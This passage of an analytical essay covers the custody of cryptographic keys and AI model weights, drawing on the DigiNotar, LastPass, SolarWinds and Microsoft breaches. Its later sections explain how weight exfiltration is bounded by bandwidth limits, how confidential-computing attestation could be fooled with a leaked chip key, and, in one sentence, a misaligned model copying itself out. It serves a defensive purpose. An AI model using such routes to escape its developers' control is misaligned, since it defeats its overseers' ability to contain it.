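A shorter certificate lifetime would have helped less at DigiNotar. The intruder made the false Google certificate on July 10, 2011, and the mass interception ran from August 4 to 29. A 45-day certificate would have expired on August 24, after most of the damage was done. A seven-day certificate would have expired before the interception began, but an intruder who controlled the CA server might have given it a later start date.

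**Human approval** of each use of a key is the remedy best tested by the DigiNotar breach. The intruder apparently could not sign card-payment certificates because the smartcard needed to sign them was in a vault. DigiNotar also had a manual procedure for website certificate requests that its software could not handle. According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, an operator needed a smartcard, a colleague to let them into the secured room, and another person's check before creating the certificate. The intruder did not need to use this procedure because the automatic one was running with the same keys.

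Requiring two people to approve each signature is practical for a root key that signs a few certificates a year. For a CA that issues a thousand a day, two people spending two minutes each per certificate would need a combined 67 hours a day, and they would soon stop reading what they approved. Approval would not have stopped SolarWinds' malicious update either, because an employee asked to approve the new version of Orion would have had no reason to refuse.

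**Outside logs** might have saved many of DigiNotar's legitimate certificates, though they would not have kept the intruder out. Fox-IT suggested placing a log server behind a one-way gateway, hardware that lets records in and nothing back out. An intruder could then stop a CA server from sending records but could not erase those already sent, and a sudden stop would itself be suspicious. With a complete list of false certificates, browser makers could have blocked them individually, as they did with Comodo's.

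DigiNotar also wasn't reading the log of its certificate status service, which was receiving queries about a serial number that matched no certificate in its records. From August 4, these queries arrived in large numbers. Fox-IT advised CAs to check their queries for unknown serial numbers. If DigiNotar had done this, it could have found the attack on Google's users more than three weeks before one of them posted about it on a forum.

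The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to signing keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. It suggested keeping some valuable logs for ten years or more. Such logs might have allowed Microsoft to determine how attackers obtained its key.

### Splitting a key among several holders

A custodian can also divide a key so that no single holder has enough to use it. To split a secret number s among three holders so that any two can recover it, the owner picks a random number a and gives holder x the share

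s + a × x.

If s is 20 and a is 3, the shares are 23, 26 and 29. The first two holders can compare their shares, see that they differ by 3, and subtract 3 from 23 to get 20. The first holder alone knows only that s plus some unknown number is 23. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime, so one share reveals nothing about s.

If the holders assemble the key on one computer, an intruder can steal it there. Some methods avoid this by having each holder compute part of a signature, so the whole key never exists in one place. The holders must also examine what they are asked to sign. If their computers approve requests automatically, an intruder can get a false request signed by sending it to all of them.

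This would have changed the LastPass case more than any other. Four senior employees each had the key that unlocked the storage key, so an intruder could succeed through any one of them. If each has a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the chance that at least one suffers it is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

Requiring two of the four to cooperate would reduce the chance to about 0.06%, if the break-ins are independent. LastPass had separated the pieces an intruder needed, but two of them came from one employee's accounts, according to TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass*. Requiring a second engineer would at least have forced the intruder to break in again, giving LastPass more time to notice. But the same intruder could have tried the same method on all four, since LastPass let its senior staff open business vaults on their own devices.

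Three separate companies should be more independent than four colleagues. If each has a 2% chance of losing its share in a year, the chance that exactly two lose theirs is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98, and the chance that all three do is 0.02³. Together these come to

0.001176 + 0.000008 ≈ 0.12%,

about a seventeenth of the 2% risk with a single custodian. Now add a 1% chance of some event that exposes all three at once:

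0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00118 ≈ 1.1%.

The shared cause accounts for nearly all of the new figure, and improving the individual custodians hardly changes it.

| Each custodian's own risk | Shared cause | Chance that at least two shares leak |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 0.12% |
| 2% | 1% | 1.12% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.03% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.22% |

Splitting the key is still worthwhile, because a single custodian exposed to the shared cause would have a risk of about 3%. But an owner who has already split a key gains more from choosing dissimilar custodians than from choosing slightly better ones.

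These figures also assume that the owner replaces the shares every year. Otherwise, an intruder who steals one share unnoticed can wait to steal another. Ignoring shared causes, the chance that two shares leak over five years is about 2.6% without replacement, compared with 0.6% with annual replacement. Such a wait is a realistic worry, since SolarWinds' intruders went undetected for nearly two years.

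Requiring all three holders would lower the chance of theft further, to 0.0008% a year. But if each holder also has a 2% chance of losing its share, for instance through bankruptcy, the owner has a 5.9% chance of being unable to use the key. Under the two-of-three arrangement, the owner can still use the key after one such loss.

### Shared software and shared algorithms

Custodians in different countries and under different owners can still run the same program, so one compromise or bug can affect them all. Through Orion, one group of intruders had a way toward many organizations' separate signing keys. eMudhra's eight weak keys had different values and belonged to different CAs, but one faulty line in a script had shortened them all. Splitting a key among three custodians would have helped little if all three had used that script to generate their shares.

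The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted each cloud provider to use a single library, meaning a shared package of code, to check tokens in all its services. Microsoft had used several, which made it harder to apply the same checks everywhere and slower to repair the fault. A single library is sensible within one company, because an intruder needs only one badly checked service. With a split key, an intruder has to defeat two of the holders, so they are safer if their software has no flaws in common.

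A weakness in a widely used algorithm is harder to avoid. In December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while separately testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The faults are in the mathematics and have always been there. The companies have not named the algorithms and see no immediate threat to the public. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

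Splitting a private key gives no protection against the worst form of such a weakness, in which an attacker can calculate the private key from the public one. The vaults, smartcards and HSMs that protect the shares don't help either. Anyone could calculate eMudhra's weak private keys this way too, but other users of the same algorithm were safe.

The remedy is to be able to change algorithms quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, measures readiness by this ability more than by confidence in any one algorithm. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than organizations are used to. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to newer US standards, which rest on different mathematics. They had planned to take several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. An ordinary custodian, with old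 devices in customers' hands, will probably need longer.

Flexibility also creates a risk, because software that supports two algorithms may let an attacker choose the weaker one. In the laboratory, researchers forced Dashlane's password manager back to an older form of encryption. A custodian that adds a new algorithm therefore also has to remove the old one, and some customers will not be ready for that.

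### Why these cases give no breach rate

The cases are a selected sample. They are well known because they were detected and disclosed, and were serious enough for governments or journalists to investigate. A customer therefore cannot use them to estimate how likely a custodian is to fail in a given year, and none of the percentages above comes from them.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures, the number of custodians and the years each operated. For example, six failures in 15 years among 200 comparable firms would be 6 in 3,000 firm-years, or 0.2% a year. Among 50 firms the rate would be 0.8%, or 1.6% if half of all failures had stayed secret. Nobody has a good figure for either the number of firms or the share of failures that remain hidden, and it isn't obvious which firms are comparable with RSA.

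The selection also affects the comparison with firms that hold their own secrets. A small company that loses a signing key may never find out, and if it does, no review board will write a report. A list of famous breaches may therefore make custodians look worse, relative to their customers, than they are. But the list may also miss breaches of custodians, since a careful spy who copies their keys and uses them sparingly may never be detected.

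The table of failures also cannot show which weaknesses are most dangerous, because it leaves out firms that were not breached. Suppose nine in ten breached firms had loose firewall rules. That would suggest the rules were dangerous if only two in ten other firms had them, but not if nine in ten did. Similarly, CAs that issue certificates all day must keep some signing keys active, and most of them have not been compromised as DigiNotar was.

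The large cloud providers that the Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed alongside Microsoft are the closest thing to a comparison group. There were only a few, and they described their own systems, so their accounts are weak evidence of how often such keys leak.

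## What the record implies for entrusting AI model weights to a custodian

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. Others have to guard weights that are worth a great deal to rivals and governments, and they often run the models on other firms' computers. The earlier cases are a useful guide to the risks, but weights differ from keys in ways that both help and hurt the defender.

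### Who holds the weights, and which keys protect them

The developer holds the original weights and needs a copy on every group of machines that serves the model to customers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists four ways to access Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model: Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Microsoft's Azure and Anthropic's own service. The list is only a rough guide to who has a copy, because customers may access a model through one company while the weights are stored on another's machines. Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds also run versions of Claude for US national security work.

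OpenAI described narrower access to its weights in 2023. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, it named Microsoft as its technology partner and said that others used its most capable models through an API, which returns answers without releasing the weights.

Several kinds of key protect a copy of the weights. One encrypts the file in storage. Employees have login keys that let them request access, and the cloud provider's administrators have keys to the machines. The chip maker may also have put signing keys in the processors.

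According to Anthropic's report, an employee who requests access to the weights needs a second employee's approval. Staff log in with hardware keys from approved devices that run only approved software, and those with special privileges must log in again every hour. Anthropic also rejects sensitive requests from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

These rules address several failures at other custodians, such as the LastPass engineer's use of a home computer for work. They would help less against someone working through an employee's approved device, as DigiCert's intruders did. The second approval might stop such an intruder if the colleague examines the request.

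### RAND's five security levels

Much current thinking about guarding weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says that it identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one. The report defines five levels of security according to the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

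| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

State agencies were probably behind the intrusions at RSA, SolarWinds and Microsoft, so a developer facing similar attackers needs at least level 4 security. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (recounted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

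The rating came from two unnamed people, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact level, but it hardly affects the larger point. According to Faisal, Anthropic's risk report in August had described sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown flaws as outside the scope of its safeguards, and had added that no other leading developer could stop them either.

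Anthropic had never aimed that high. When it strengthened its security in May 2025, it said that its more than 100 controls were meant mainly for sophisticated attackers who did not work for a state. Earlier that month, it had revised the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, whereas the previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). The revision made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic adopted it, although Anthropic did publish the change.

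The most ambitious plan for level 5 is the March draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The nonprofit task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to. Security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but that does not commit either company to following it.

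Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response to SolarWinds, thinks the laboratories could do much more and should be required to. There is a good argument for requiring it, because commercial pressure to protect weights is likely to be weaker than it was for SecurID seeds. A stolen seed endangered the customer whose network it protected, so customers had reason to demand better security. Stolen weights do little direct harm to the model's users. The developer loses its lead, and the public bears the risk that the thief will misuse the model.

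### Why encryption and replacement are not enough

A hardware security module (HSM) can keep a private key inside one device because making a signature is a small calculation. A large AI model runs on many specialized chips, called accelerators, which need the weights unencrypted. Encrypting the stored file protects the weights from someone who steals a disk or a backup, but an intruder who controls the machine running the model may be able to copy them once they are decrypted.

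Splitting the storage key among several custodians has the same limit. The split makes an unauthorized copy of the model harder to start, but it does not hide the weights from a machine already running the model.

A stolen copy of a model's weights also can't be revoked. RSA could replace its tokens and browsers could reject DigiNotar's root, because those secrets worked only as long as somebody else's system accepted them. Stolen weights keep working on any suitable computer whatever the developer does afterwards, even if it trains a new model. LastPass's stolen vaults are a closer comparison, but customers could change many of the passwords in them.

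A thief who has copied a model can run it privately without coming back. The developer's usual filters would not be in place, and no public log would record the model's use. Whoever attacked Lockheed, by contrast, had to log in to its network, where the company noticed their activity.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) recommends hiding an identifying mark in the weights. This is cheap and could help investigators prove where a copy came from, but they would first have to find the copy.

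Stolen model weights lose some of their value over time, because a three-year-old model will probably be well behind newer ones, whereas a stolen key to a bank's network may be as valuable in three years as it is today. This somewhat limits the developer's loss to competitors. But if the model can help someone build a weapon, its instructions will be just as dangerous after a better model appears.

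### What size gives the defender

If each of RSA's 40 million seeds took 16 bytes, the whole collection came to

40,000,000 × 16 bytes = 640 megabytes.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes two terabytes, about 3,000 times as much. The time needed to send a file of size M at rate r is

T = M / r,

which gives these results for a fast connection and a heavily restricted one:

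| What the thief copies | At 10 gigabits a second | At one gigabyte an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 640 megabytes of seeds | Half a second | 38 minutes |
| Two terabytes of weights | 27 minutes | 83 days |

A developer can protect weights by limiting how much data leaves the place that holds them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that the developer then doesn't have to predict the method of attack, because if only ten gigabytes leave a data center, no thief can have taken more than that over the network. The same limit would not protect a CA's private key, which can be as short as 48 bytes.

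The delay also gives staff a chance to notice. Suppose they have a 2% chance of detecting the theft on any given day. The thief's chance of sending everything over 83 days without being caught is

0.98⁸³ ≈ 19%.

If the transfer takes eight days, the chance rises to about 85%. Brown and colleagues found that compression could cut the time from months to days, though they tested it on models far smaller than the leading ones. A developer should therefore base its limit on how small a useful copy could be, with a wide margin for error.

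Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites the company as an example of their use. Anthropic's systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual volumes. The company hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still find it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. It gave no figure for the limit, but reported that imposing one had the side benefit of forcing it to learn where its data was going.

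The difficulty is that customers need outbound traffic too. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives about ten pages of text a day. At 3,000 bytes a page, 100 million users would receive

100,000,000 × 10 × 3,000 bytes = 3 terabytes a day,

which is more than the weights. A limit of one gigabyte an hour is thus possible for a research system or a storage site, but not for the whole of a popular service. Anything close to normal traffic would leave room for a thief who could disguise weights as answers.

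A developer can partly solve this by compressing answers before they cross the boundary and setting a lower cap on outgoing data, since text compresses much better than weights do. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* also recommends letting a message out only if it matches an incoming request. A thief with many customer accounts could still make requests, so the developer also needs to check that the answers came from the model.

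Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an intruder cannot raise it by changing a setting. They would keep the weights in isolated areas, each inside a single building, and carry any larger transfer on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this may make training one model across distant sites infeasible. They also say the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave. The method therefore suits a model doing research inside the company better than one serving the public.

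The same limits would help against a model that tried to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned AI model as a distinct kind of insider and expect most defenses against states to help against it too.

### Confidential computing moves trust to the chip maker

A developer that rents a cloud's machines may want to keep the cloud's own administrators from reading the weights. Confidential computing is a way of doing this, in which the processor isolates the model and signs proof of what it is running. The details vary, but it works roughly like this:

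1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the model's program starts, the processor puts it in encrypted memory that the machine's operating system cannot read.
3. The processor signs a report containing a hash of the program.
4. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
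5. If both are correct, the server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that extends this protection to the accelerators and the connections between them. The system protects the weights while the model runs, which encrypted storage cannot do. An intruder who takes over the cloud's operating system should see only encrypted data.

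The key server's check resembles a browser's check of a website certificate, with the chip maker in place of the certificate authority (CA). Someone who has a chip's signing key can run a program that saves the weights and put the approved hash in a false report. The key server would accept the report, as cloud services accepted forged identity tokens from the SolarWinds intruders. The developer may later reject that chip, but cannot get the stolen copy of the weights back.

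Researchers have shown that such keys can leak. AMD's processors derive their signing key from a secret seed and the version of their internal software, which should prevent old software from calculating the key for a newer version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how an attacker who can run code on an outdated version can extract the seed from the first generation of these processors without physical access to the chip. The attacker can then calculate the keys for newer versions, so a customer could receive proof of an update that the machine never installed.

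That attack concerns an older generation of processors, and a developer can reduce the danger by accepting reports only from chips it has registered. If it accepts reports from any genuine chip, a thief needs the key from just one. Stealing a manufacturer's root key would be worse, because the thief could certify chips that didn't exist.

Other attacks require physical access to the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, cites two, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which researchers disclosed in 2025 and presented at a security conference in 2026. In both, the attacker puts a device on the connection between a processor and its memory. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop. That exclusion is a problem for a developer that distrusts its host, because the host's technicians can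 open the machines.

Confidential computing is still worth having because it should stop many remote intruders and curious administrators. A physical attack on one machine is also harder to repeat across a data center than using a stolen password. But one successful attack may be enough to steal a model, whereas eavesdropping on one customer exposes only that customer's data. The draft standard therefore calls for tamper-resistant accelerators, and for developers to test a sample before accepting a delivery.

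It also identifies gaps in current products. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends partly on a separate processor from another maker, so a flaw in either product could expose the weights. An attacker might also combine several individually permitted operations to leak data. Better hardware takes years to design, so a developer that waits until it needs the protection will have to use whatever chip makers already sell.

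### Whether a large cloud would guard them better

A large cloud can probably provide some protections that a young laboratory could not build in time. The draft for level 5 calls for radio shielding, entrances that let one person through at a time, and a rule that nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone. Amazon already runs separate clouds for classified US government data, while a laboratory that has grown quickly may still be working out which employees need access to what.

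Some recent evidence suggests that AI laboratories are vulnerable. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September 2026 that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. A break-in does not necessarily bring an intruder close to the weights, but the attackers OpenAI has to worry about most have far more people and money than Hacktron.

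Size and experience don't guarantee good custody, though. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, lost a signing key that could open mailboxes around the world and never established how.

The main objection is that a new custodian rarely replaces the old one. The laboratory's researchers still need to work with the weights, so an intruder can attack either the laboratory or the cloud. With invented numbers, suppose a laboratory that keeps everything itself has a 2% chance of losing its weights in a year. Moving them to a cloud halves the risk from the laboratory's side to 1%, but adds a 0.5% risk at the cloud. The new total is

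1 − 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 1.5%,

so the move is worthwhile. If the laboratory puts copies in three such clouds, the risk becomes

1 − 0.99 × 0.995³ ≈ 2.5%,

which is worse than keeping the weights at home. Two clouds roughly break even. The calculation assumes independent failures, and each cloud holds a complete copy, so a thief needs to succeed at only one. Dividing a key among three custodians has the opposite effect.

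Developers have commercial reasons to use several clouds. Their customers already have accounts with different providers, and perhaps no single provider has enough spare accelerators. A developer could still keep its newest model in one well-guarded place and distribute older ones more widely, though it would lose some sales.

Partners can also create ways to access a model without holding its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, which they could access for about two weeks in 2026. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the weights. Anthropic could cut the contractors off because they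 could reach the model only through its service. It could not have done so if they had copied the weights.

A custodian can lock up a model's weights more easily than the methods used to build it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that those methods are spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and that someone can reveal some of them in a short conversation. Custody also doesn't prevent rivals from training their own models on the model's answers. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).
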